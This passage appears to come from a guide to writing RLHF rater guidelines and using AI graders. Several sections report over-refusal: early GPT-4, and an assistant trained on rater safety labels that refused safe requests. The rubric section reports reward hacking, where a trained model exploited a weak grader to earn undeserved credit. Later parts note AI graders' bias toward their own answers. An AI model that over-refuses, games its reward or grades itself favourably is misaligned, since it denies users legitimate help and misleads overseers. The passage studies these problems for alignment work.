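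The weak points in the rule are the words "much" and "slightly". Suppose 80% of raters think each condition holds for the original pair, and each rater's three judgements are independent. Then 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would think all three hold, so raters would split almost evenly and the reward model would learn a lead of only about 0.05 points for A. If 95% of raters accepted each condition, 86% would pick A and the lead would be about 1.8 points. Adding a few examples of what counts as "slightly less truthful" would probably improve these labels more than another rule would.

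### Whose judgement the instructions ask for

All of this assumes that raters should apply OpenAI's priorities. A developer could instead want the raters' own views, and it needs to decide this before writing the instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call guidelines prescriptive if they tell raters to apply one specified view, and descriptive if they ask raters for their own. A social media company that removes posts under its own policy needs prescriptive labels, an example that *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also uses. A researcher studying how people's ideas of hate speech differ needs descriptive ones.

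The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines determines how to interpret disagreement between raters. Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement means that a rater misapplied the rules or that the rules were inadequate, and someone should find out which. Under descriptive guidelines, it may be what the developer wanted to find or it may be a mistake, and the two are hard to tell apart without a correct answer to check against.

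Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by splitting 60 people into three groups of 20 and having everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% |

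The middle row matters most for guideline writers. Asking raters to apply criteria with only a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their personal feelings. The posts that divided one group also tended to divide the other. Raters given only a short definition seem to fall back on their own views, even though the question is worded as if an official standard exists. The experiment covered only one yes/no task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to comparisons between assistant answers.

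Developers should state whether they want labellers to apply the developer's view or their own, so that agreement between labellers and the developer can be interpreted. In Anthropic's early data, crowdworkers had low agreement with the company's researchers. That is a poor result if Anthropic wanted them to apply its view, but if it wanted their own views, it shows only that the two groups differ.

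Instructions for descriptive labels are easy to write, but the labels are expensive to collect properly because a developer has to decide whose views it wants and then recruit enough of those people to judge each item. Röttger and colleagues give the example of Sap and colleagues, who had 641 people label the toxicity of 15 examples. With only one or two raters per pair, a developer learns very little about how opinions differ.

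Raters may not have a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer survey questions without holding an opinion, make one up on the spot from cues in the question, or understand the same question differently. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better, since removing raters also changes whose views remain. But the changes mean that a developer can't assume that all variation in descriptive labels reflects real differences of opinion.

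### Extension, evidence and authority

A developer might want raters' own views because the raters have relevant knowledge, or because they have a right to be heard. Coyne (2026) separates these reasons in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* and so identifies three possible roles for raters.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for the developer, who doesn't have time to judge every pair. They should answer as the developer would, and the developer can overrule any label. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences.

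Under the evidence model, raters tell the developer something it doesn't already know. This can be a fact, such as whether a medicine dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive. If the developer disagrees with the raters, it has a reason to reconsider its view.

Under the authority model, raters have some right to decide because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decision counts even when there is no correct answer. A lone crowdworker has no such right. For the model to apply, the raters would have to be a random or representative group, and the developer would have to agree to accept their decisions.

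Suppose 100 raters split 70 to 30 over an answer. The table shows how the developer should interpret the split in each case. The sample questions are Coyne's, and the amount of detail is an inference from what each role requires.

| Role of raters | A question that fits | Detail in the instructions | Meaning of a 70–30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | High, with priorities and worked cases | At least 30 labels depart from the policy, or the policy is unclear |
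| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | High on how to check, with no hint of the conclusion | At least 30 raters are wrong, so look for expertise |
| Evidence about opinion | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Low | Opinion is divided, and the percentage is itself the result |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Low, but with an explanation of what the decision affects | A vote, which the majority normally wins |

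Instructions cause problems when they don't specify the rater's role. InstructGPT's raters read that their job was to ensure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne argues that a rater can't tell from this whether to follow OpenAI's idea of harm, the community's or their own, and that the labels will mix all three. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests it may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low in this field.

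The criticism is a little harsh on InstructGPT, since its instructions defined each word at some length. It applies better to developers who supply only the words. Coyne has no experiment showing that fragmentation lowers agreement, but the hate speech study offers indirect support, because raters with a short definition behaved much like raters who gave their personal opinions.

The roles can also be hard to separate. Coyne counts the Sparrow rules as an example of the evidence model, because a rater can detect whether an answer offers financial advice. But DeepMind had already decided that Sparrow shouldn't offer any, so the same label also extends DeepMind's judgement.

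Coyne recommends using different roles for different criteria. The company can decide on tone, people who know about medicine can check doses, and a representative group can decide whether the assistant should take sides on politically contested questions. OpenAI instead set a prescriptive rule on politics, telling ChatGPT reviewers not to favour any political group. It published that part of its guidelines, which at least lets outsiders object.

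Coyne's proposal would be expensive, and it only works if the schema records the criteria separately. Someone must also decide how much each criterion counts in training.

### Gaps in the instructions

Even a developer that knows whose judgement it wants will leave things out of its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* acknowledges that the company's models were still brittle after RLHF and sometimes behaved in undesired ways on prompts "where instructions to labelers were underspecified". OpenAI had steered the models partly by telling contractors to reward refusals to certain classes of prompts. An early version of GPT-4 also refused innocent requests and hedged too much.

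One of these problems may have led to the other, though OpenAI mentions both without claiming a link. If contractors know that they should reward refusals of dangerous requests, but not which requests count as dangerous, their safest choice is to reward a refusal whenever they are in doubt.

Mu and colleagues report that in another OpenAI experiment, some raters ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. The preference is understandable, because a phone number looks more useful than general encouragement to seek help, but the raters didn't consider where the user might be.

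An extra line could have prevented this, such as "Prefer a crisis service in the user's country. If the country is unknown, prefer an answer that helps the user find one." It is hard to know that the line is needed, because if most raters on a project share the same assumption, they will agree with one another and the labels will show no sign of a problem. Somebody has to read the winning answers and consider which users they would fail.

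Having several judges apply the same text to difficult requests can expose other gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. They generated requests that put two values in conflict, collected answers from OpenAI models, and had three language models judge whether each answer complied. Each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers.

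In one case, a parent with religious objections asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one. One judge accepted the answer because nothing in it was false. Another rejected it because leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate. Both readings are defensible, so the instructions need an example that shows whether an omission can count as inaccuracy. Asking the judges to be more careful wouldn't help.

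Zhang and colleagues found a different gap when a user wanted instructions for making weapons for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a firearm, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others didn't. The judges passed every answer. This gap is serious for preference data because raters have to rank two answers even when both follow the rules, and guidelines that only separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones don't help them do that.

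The researchers deliberately chose difficult requests, so these rates don't show how often the same problems would occur in ordinary use. For revising guidelines, the individual cases are more useful than the percentages.

### What raters decide when principles conflict

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much written principles leave to the judge. They sorted pairs of answers into three groups: consensus, where at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other; conflict, where different principles favour different answers; and indifference, where no principle favours either answer. The tulip pair is a conflict, because truthfulness favours B and helpfulness favours A. Without the false remark, it would be a consensus for A.

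Researchers applied 21 principles, such as avoiding racism and being helpful, to Anthropic's harmlessness data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which answer in a pair each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or had no bearing on the choice.

When the principles agreed on the better answer, the human label still favoured the other one in 28.9% of Anthropic's pairs and 14.4% of PKU's. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, which is too strong because the original raters had never seen the 21 principles. GPT-4o's reading of the principles may also be wrong. When GPT-4o chose between the same answers overall, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that effectively compared the model with itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different developer,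 went against it in 9.3% of Anthropic's pairs. GPT-4o's peculiarities may therefore account for some of the human disagreement, but probably not most of it.

The study's method is more useful than its main results. Whenever two principles conflict, the label shows which one the rater put first. A developer can count these cases to find the order of priority that raters actually used, then compare it with the order in the guidelines. Suppose truthfulness and helpfulness conflict in 200 pairs, and the guidelines' owners think the exception for helpfulness applies to 40 of them. Raters should then put truthfulness first in the other 160. If they did so in only 90, they were following a different rule from the written one.

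In Anthropic's harmlessness data, raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness, obedience or free speech, which makes sense for data about harm. But no principle took priority in every conflict. Reward models trained on the labels learned a similar order, which differed from the raters' order for only 14% to 21% of pairs of principles. A reward model can therefore learn a ranking from raters even if nobody wrote it down.

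It is less clear whether the raters' ranking of the principles carries over to the assistant. The assistants that Buyl and colleagues trained with these reward models ranked many of the principles differently from the raters. But the researchers measured those rankings by having the assistants choose between existing answers, and an assistant might write a different kind of answer from the kind it chooses.

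Vague wording also gives judges more discretion. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from the published constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. Small individual differences can produce that result. Five judges who each departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time, independently of one another, would also fail to be unanimous about half the time. But the share was above 85% for the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which seems hard to apply to ordinary requests such as a question about freezing rice.

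He and colleagues also told the judges how to read a rule, for instance narrowly or according to its broad purpose. On the five most disputed rules, judges generally disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no such guidance. The best way of reading differed from rule to rule. This is easy to apply to rater guidelines, although the evidence comes from models. For example, a narrow reading of "do not give medical advice" covers diagnoses and doses, while a broad reading also rules out telling a tired user to go to bed earlier. The guidelines should specify which reading applies.

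Lawmakers sometimes leave room for discretion on purpose. A broad rule can cover cases they didn't foresee, and people who disagree about details can still accept its general wording. He et al. point out that this works in law because courts interpret broad rules and follow earlier decisions. A labelling project with broad rules needs some equivalent, such as a person who decides difficult pairs and a record of those decisions that every rater can search.

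### The case against very long guidelines

Longer guidelines can fill gaps and clarify vague words, but as Röttger and colleagues note, they require more training and more time per item, and some cases will still fall outside them. Facebook's guidelines for content moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. At two minutes a page, a new rater would need ten hours to read a document of that length once, and would then have to remember which page applied to each item.

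Adding rules also creates more possible conflicts between them. Five rules form 10 pairs that could conflict, 21 rules form 210, and 56 rules form 1,540. A strict ranking settles all of these conflicts at once, but every exception to the ranking must then be written out separately. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles will leave fewer response pairs that no principle covers, but will probably produce more conflicts.

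How long the instructions should be depends partly on who is labelling. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends short, simple guidelines for crowdworkers, who are paid per item and may turn down a project with complicated reference material. Vendors' staff and full-time employees can use longer documents if they can search them easily. It also suggests putting a summary with representative examples inside each task, so that raters can see the guidance and the item together.

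Long guidelines have another drawback that better formatting can't fix. When detailed instructions raised agreement on hate speech from about 74% to 94%, some raters were presumably following the instructions rather than their own views of what was hateful, so the labels no longer recorded what they thought. This is fine when a company wants to apply its own policy, but it is a problem when the company wants to know what its users would find offensive. It can also hide a minority's objections, especially if nobody from that minority helped write the rules.

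None of this evidence shows at what length guidelines become too long. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines produced clearly more consistent labels than a short definition, but they didn't test a range of lengths. A sensible compromise is to have every rater learn a short core, containing the definitions, the order of priority and its exceptions, and to provide a searchable collection of decided cases. The task screen can then show only the cases relevant to the current request. On a small sample of pairs, the developer can also ask raters, "Which answer do you personally prefer?", and store the replies separately from the training labels.

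## Deciding whether people or AI graders apply the rules

A developer with written rules can give them to an AI grader instead of human raters. For *Constitutional AI* in 2022, Anthropic had a model apply written rules to pick the less harmful of two answers, then trained a reward model on the picks.

An AI grader can also score each answer during training, as soon as the assistant writes it, which no team of human raters could do. The developer then doesn't have to store judgements or train a reward model on them, because the grader applies the written rules directly.

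The choice between human raters and AI graders matters most when a rule changes. Suppose a developer has 50,000 stored human judgements made under the rule "prefer the shorter answer if both are correct", and then adds "and equally complete". The developer has to work out which pairs the change affects and pay raters to look at them again. If an AI grader applies the rule during training instead, the developer edits the rule and starts another run.

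Direct scoring also avoids a weakness of reward models, which aren't given the guidelines and so can learn "shorter is better" without the condition the guidelines attach to it. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI saw an extreme case of this when the first assistant they trained on raters' safety labels refused every safe request in their test.

### How Rule-Based Rewards work

OpenAI's alternative, Rule-Based Rewards, was an early and influential form of direct scoring. The company had used it since the launch of GPT-4, according to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

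The method starts from a content policy and a behaviour policy. In the experiments, the content policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigned one of three responses to each category of request:

- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help.
- **Soft refusal:** for users who talk about harming themselves, a reply that acknowledges how they feel but gives no methods.
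- **Comply:** a normal answer, including to safe requests that merely look dangerous.

The researchers then split these policies into propositions, which are yes/no statements about an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology." They did this because they had noticed that language models judge narrow statements more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy. The grader reads one proposition with a few worked examples and answers "yes" or "no". The researchers use the probability it gives to "yes", so an uncertain verdict counts for less than a confident one.

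Rules combine the propositions into five ranked classes. When the assistant should refuse outright, an ideal answer apologises, declines and doesn't judge the user. A refusal with a small flaw in style falls into the class below, and any answer with disallowed content goes in the lowest class. The researchers calculate each class's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its propositions, then rescale the results so that the five probabilities add up to 1.

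The total score adds all this to the score from an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI had trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, each $\phi_i$ is the probability of one proposition or class, and $w_i$ is its weight. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response.

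To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. Nobody had to rank them, since the rules already imply the order. The researchers then chose the weights that minimise a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which answer $y_a$ should rank above answer $y_b$:

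$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\bigr)$$

The loss for a pair is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. For example, suppose a user asks for a program that steals passwords, and the grader is certain about every proposition:

| Answer | Reward model's score | Judgemental | Disallowed content | Total with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
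| Short apology and refusal | 1.0 | No | No | 1.0 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 1.2 | Yes | No | 0.0 |
| Working program | 2.0 | No | Yes | −1.0 |

The reward model alone puts the program first, because it learned only what is helpful. Weights of −1.2 for judgemental language and −3.0 for disallowed content are the smallest that reverse the order with a 1-point gap at each step. Larger weights wouldn't reduce the loss further, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss always falls a little more as the gap grows. Because the loss stops falling at a fixed gap, the rules change the order where necessary, while the reward model's score still determines how answers rank on qualities such as clear writing.

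Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. When the researchers set the weights by hand instead, the assistant generally refused more safe requests.

People still had to check the grader. The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves, proposition by proposition, and rewrote the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs well. The size of the grader made a large difference to its accuracy on this gold set:

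| Grader | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 44% |
| Small | 68% |
| Medium | 75% |
| Large (comparable in size to GPT-4) | 94% |

The smallest grader was less accurate than a coin toss. Accuracy on new answers may be somewhat lower than these figures, because the researchers had used the gold set for tuning. In training, the larger graders mainly reduced over-refusal, while the share of unsafe answers stayed about the same.

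### Rules against rater labels

Mu and colleagues trained three large assistants. The first learned only from helpfulness data, the second also learned from raters' safety labels, which the researchers had already corrected, and the third used the rules. Team members then judged the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

| Safety training | Answers that were not unsafe | Safe requests not refused |
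|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Rater labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed more than half of the unsafe answers. They may not have increased over-refusal, because the share of safe requests the assistant accepted was 1.1 points lower than without safety training, which is within the margin of error. Rater labels removed every unsafe answer, but the assistant then refused about 15% of safe requests.

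Which result is better depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal. Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into one score that weighs them equally, and the rules score 97.1 against 91.7 for rater labels. Equal weights seem reasonable for a request about a recipe that looks suspicious, but a developer might well prefer the rater labels for a request about nerve gas, because they scored 100% on avoiding unsafe answers.

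The assistant trained with rater labels was also the safest on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Automated checks found that 99.8% of its answers were not unsafe, compared with 96.0% for the assistant trained with rules and 69.3% for the one trained with neither. These checks reused the propositions from training, but Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier from Meta, ranked the assistants in the same order.

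The raters in this comparison had labelled similar prompts for months under detailed instructions, so inexperience doesn't explain the refusals. They had also labelled far more than 518 answers. When the researchers cut the rater data to that number, the assistant trained on it did slightly worse on both measures than either of the others, although different raters had labelled the two sets.

### From refusals to rubrics

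Since OpenAI's work on refusals, researchers have extended direct scoring to open questions by giving each prompt its own rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey dozens of such methods in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, and group Rule-Based Rewards with those that break a rubric into yes/no items.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a simple version. A language model writes a rubric for each prompt, usually from a reference answer, and gives each criterion a weight. A grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion ($c_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not), and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

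$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Their weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Here is how such a rubric might score the two answers about tulip bulbs, where A was thorough but wrong about the flower's origin, and B said only to plant in autumn:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
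| Says to plant in autumn | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the correct depth | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Says which end goes up | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Makes no false statements | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.72** | **0.59** |

A wins, as it did under InstructGPT's rule for raters. But that rule required raters to consider how serious the mistake was, which this rubric leaves out. If A had instead claimed that tulip bulbs are safe to eat raw, it would still have scored 0.72, unless the rubric included a criterion about eating them.

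To test the approach, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with different rewards and scored it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
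| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

In these rubric runs, having the grader read the whole rubric and give a single mark worked better than the fixed weighted sum. In a separate test, removing the importance labels did no harm. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score, so coverage seems to have mattered more than exact weights. Generic criteria used for every prompt, such as "response is concise", did poorly.

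With direct scoring, developers pay to run the grader instead of paying for labelling. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and had about 7.5 criteria for each prompt, so grading every criterion separately takes about 120 judgements per prompt. A single pass over 20,000 prompts would take about 2.4 million judgements, which gives developers a strong reason to choose a cheap grader.

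### What a cheap grader teaches

A weakness of the HealthBench scores is that the same cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the rewards in training and graded the test. An assistant that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would therefore have looked better on the test too.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this kind of exploitation happens. They trained a small model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as grader. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit, and asked three frontier models from different companies to check them. The table shows the share of new credits that all three rejected:

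| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, the model with the weak grader mostly learned to get undeserved credit. Its HealthBench score peaked early and then lost a quarter of what it had gained, while the model with the stronger grader kept improving to the end. So the gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported are probably partly real, but their exact size is doubtful.

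Before training began, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria. But a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on answers that training has pushed towards the grader's mistakes, so a developer needs to check the grader again during training.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In about a third of the mistakes, the criterion asked for several things and the grader gave credit for meeting only some of them. In another third, the grader gave credit for a point that the answer had only implied. In the rest, the grader gave credit to an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. Rubric writers can reduce the first kind by putting only one requirement in each criterion.

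A stronger grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, but graders judging without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly gave credit for things an answer contained, and no criterion had a negative weight, so adding another claim could easily raise an answer's score but would rarely lower it.

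### Who should write the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics did as well as human ones, but only when the model had a reference answer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without one. It contains 1,147 difficult pairs, many chosen because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Experts wrote a rubric for each prompt before seeing the answers.

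Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer in 56% of pairs without a rubric, 58% with a rubric it had written, and 85% with the experts' rubric. Six other models showed gaps of similar size. In safety, the worst category, the figures were 25% with Gemini's own rubrics and 91% with the experts'.

In one pair, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the assistant to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that uses a made-up rate of 3%.

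The researchers deliberately used hard pairs, so the accuracy figures don't apply to everyday prompts. The gap between the two kinds of rubric is more informative, because nothing else differed. It suggests that a developer can spend less on writing rubrics for questions with known answers, but should have people write the rubrics about safety and missing information.

Even with the experts' rubrics, the AI grader got about 15% of pairs wrong. In some of these, it noted that an answer had failed an essential requirement but chose that answer anyway because its explanation was better. Human raters make this mistake too, but a developer can prevent it in an AI grader by having a program combine the grader's yes/no verdicts.

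### Adapting guidelines written for people

Many developers already have guidelines for human raters and would like to reuse them with AI graders. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) tested this on a different kind of labelling, marking the names of diseases and other medical terms in research abstracts.

They first gave each model a short prompt, and then the full guidelines that human annotators had used. Finally, they had the model improve the guidelines by repeating these steps:

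1. The model labels ten documents for which the correct labels exist.
2. A comparison with the correct labels finds the most frequent type of error.
3. The model explains the error and writes one general rule to prevent it, with exceptions.
4. The model adds the rule to the guidelines and labels the documents again.

The process ends when a new rule brings no improvement, and the last change is then discarded. The researchers measured the results on 100 other documents with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model either misses terms or marks wrong ones. These are the results for disease names:

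| Model | Short prompt | Original guidelines | Refined guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from giving the model the original guidelines. Refining them typically added 0.01 to 0.03 across the three datasets, and for DeepSeek the gains could have been due to chance. One reason the gains were small is that new rules cause new errors. In one run, a rule about lists of symptoms cut a common type of omission from seven cases to one, but the model also started to mark some phrases it should have left unmarked.

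Refinement costs around $4 and takes about half an hour with GPT-5 on the largest dataset, so a small gain may still be worth having. But marking disease names follows settled conventions that a model can learn from ten documents. Judging whether an answer is "appropriately warm" probably doesn't, so there is little reason to expect the same numbers for preference data.

### When graders read the same text differently

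Some disagreements between graders come from the text of the rules, as in Zhang and colleagues' October 2025 stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec. Of the 5,000 answers in the test, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%, and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%.

Agreement of 68% to 77% overstates how consistent the graders were, because graders who flagged answers at random, at the same rates as they did, would have agreed on about 52%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42. This is about what Dsouza and Kovatchev's students achieved with almost no instructions, although their task was quite different.

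No grader was simply stricter than the others. When a user asked for a bank's formula for approving loans, o3 objected that the answer gave financial advice without a disclaimer, while Claude accepted it as an educational example. Another user asked the assistant to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the assistant declined. Gemini approved of the refusal because the spec lets the assistant push back in the user's interest, but Claude objected because the spec also lets users have their own material transformed.

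A developer that trains with one of these graders adopts its reading of every such case, usually without knowing it. Combining several graders doesn't settle these cases, because the result then depends on the voting rule. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one grader's objection was enough. It is better to read the disputed cases and add the missing ruling to the text, as one would for human raters.

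### Errors that every label shares

If one of 100 human raters misunderstands a rule, about 1% of the labels are affected, and comparing raters will probably reveal the problem. An AI grader that misapplies the rule will bias every label that depends on it in the same direction. Those labels will be consistent, so comparing them with one another won't reveal the mistake.

Using several graders helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three graders are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they are all wrong about the same answers, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. Real graders fall in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer.

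Switching to another type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster models built for making decisions, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. Some of these errors may arise because raters follow conventions that nobody wrote into the rubric.

AI graders also tend to favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Some graders were over 50% more likely to miss a broken rule when they had written the answer themselves. The effect varied a lot between graders and was often too small to distinguish from chance. Using a panel of five graders from different model families reduced it but didn't remove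 it.

In a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), telling AI graders which model had written each answer unexpectedly reduced their bias towards their own answers by about 8%. Hiding the names is therefore not much of a safeguard. Removing the rubric made little difference, and seven of eight graders still showed the bias.

This bias clearly distorts comparisons between different companies' models. Its effect on training is less certain, because the assistant's answers are compared only with one another, and a bonus that they all receive doesn't change their ranking. But a grader from the same family as the assistant may overlook faults they share. Using a grader from another developer is a sensible precaution, though its benefit is limited because models from different developers also share some errors.

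### The judgements to keep for people

AI graders work best where somebody can state the rule. OpenAI gives essay writing as a case where this is hard, and suggests combining rules with human preferences. A rule can ban slang, while raters' preferences teach the reward model what makes an essay coherent. The formula for Rule-Based Rewards already allows this, because it adds a score based on the rules to the score from a reward model trained on people's choices.

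The same division works within a single answer. An AI grader can check whether a refusal contains an apology, but human raters are better suited to judging whether the apology sounds sincere. If two people who know the policy well can't agree on whether a proposition is true of an answer, the proposition isn't ready for an AI grader.

OpenAI also acknowledges that moving safety checks from people to models reduces human oversight and can amplify the models' biases. In the experiments, people labelled only 518 answers on safety, and each label recorded whether a known proposition was true. Sparrow's raters, by contrast, found harms that none of the specific rules covered, which a grader limited to answering yes or no to 20 fixed questions could not report.

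Some of the money saved by using AI graders should therefore pay for people to compare answers without the rubric. A developer can show raters a random sample of pairs, each with one answer from before training and one from after, and ask only which is better. If the raters prefer the old answers while the rubric scores keep rising, as graders without a rubric did in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the rubric is missing something that people care about.

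## Testing the scheme on a small sample and measuring agreement

Guidelines can confuse labellers even when they seem clear to the people who wrote them. A developer can find many of these problems cheaply by having a few people label a small batch of pairs before paying for thousands.

### Running a pilot

A pilot usually goes like this:

1. The owners of the guidelines judge some pairs themselves and write a first draft.
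2. At least two people label about 50 pairs without seeing each other's choices.
3. Somebody works out how often they agreed, separately for each category of request.
4. The labellers go through their disagreements and point to the words in the guidelines that led to each choice.
5. The owners rewrite those parts.
6. The labellers judge a new batch under the new version, and the cycle repeats until agreement is good enough.
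7. Full labelling begins, with a gold set mixed into the ordinary work.

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) recommends a sample of 40 to 50 items and finds that two rounds are usually enough. It also gives labellers an "I don't know" option, because a forced choice hides the items the draft doesn't cover.

Discussing the disagreements is usually more useful than the agreement score. If two people disagree about the tulip answers because they read "only slightly less truthful" differently, the scheme's owners learn which phrase needs an example.

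A batch of 50 pairs is large enough to expose common gaps in the scheme. If a gap affects 5% of pairs, a random batch has a 92% chance of containing at least one affected pair, but if it affects 1%, the chance is only about 40%. Developers should therefore add rare but important requests to the batch, such as safe questions that look dangerous. The same batch gives only a rough measure of agreement. If two people agree on 75% of the 50 pairs, their true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from 63% to 87%.

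Agreement can also fall after a revision. For *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two people sorted remarks from supportive conversations into nine categories, over four rounds of ten dialogues each. Agreement fell to a kappa of 0.426 after the team simplified the procedure, then rose to 0.642 and 0.667 in the last two rounds. A developer that abandoned the scheme after the drop would have discarded a usable one.

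People who took part in the discussions remember decisions that were never written down, so a good final test of the guideline uses people who weren't there. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, had two newcomers label 10% of the data. Their agreement was 0.9 on one score and 0.78 on the other, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the two main raters, so the written guideline seems to have worked for people who had missed the discussions.

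### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. Its weakness is that raters also agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each used each label as often as they actually did but ignored the content.

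| | Choosing answer A or B | Marking answers as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 75% | 88% |
| How each rater labels | A half the time | Harmful 10% of the time |
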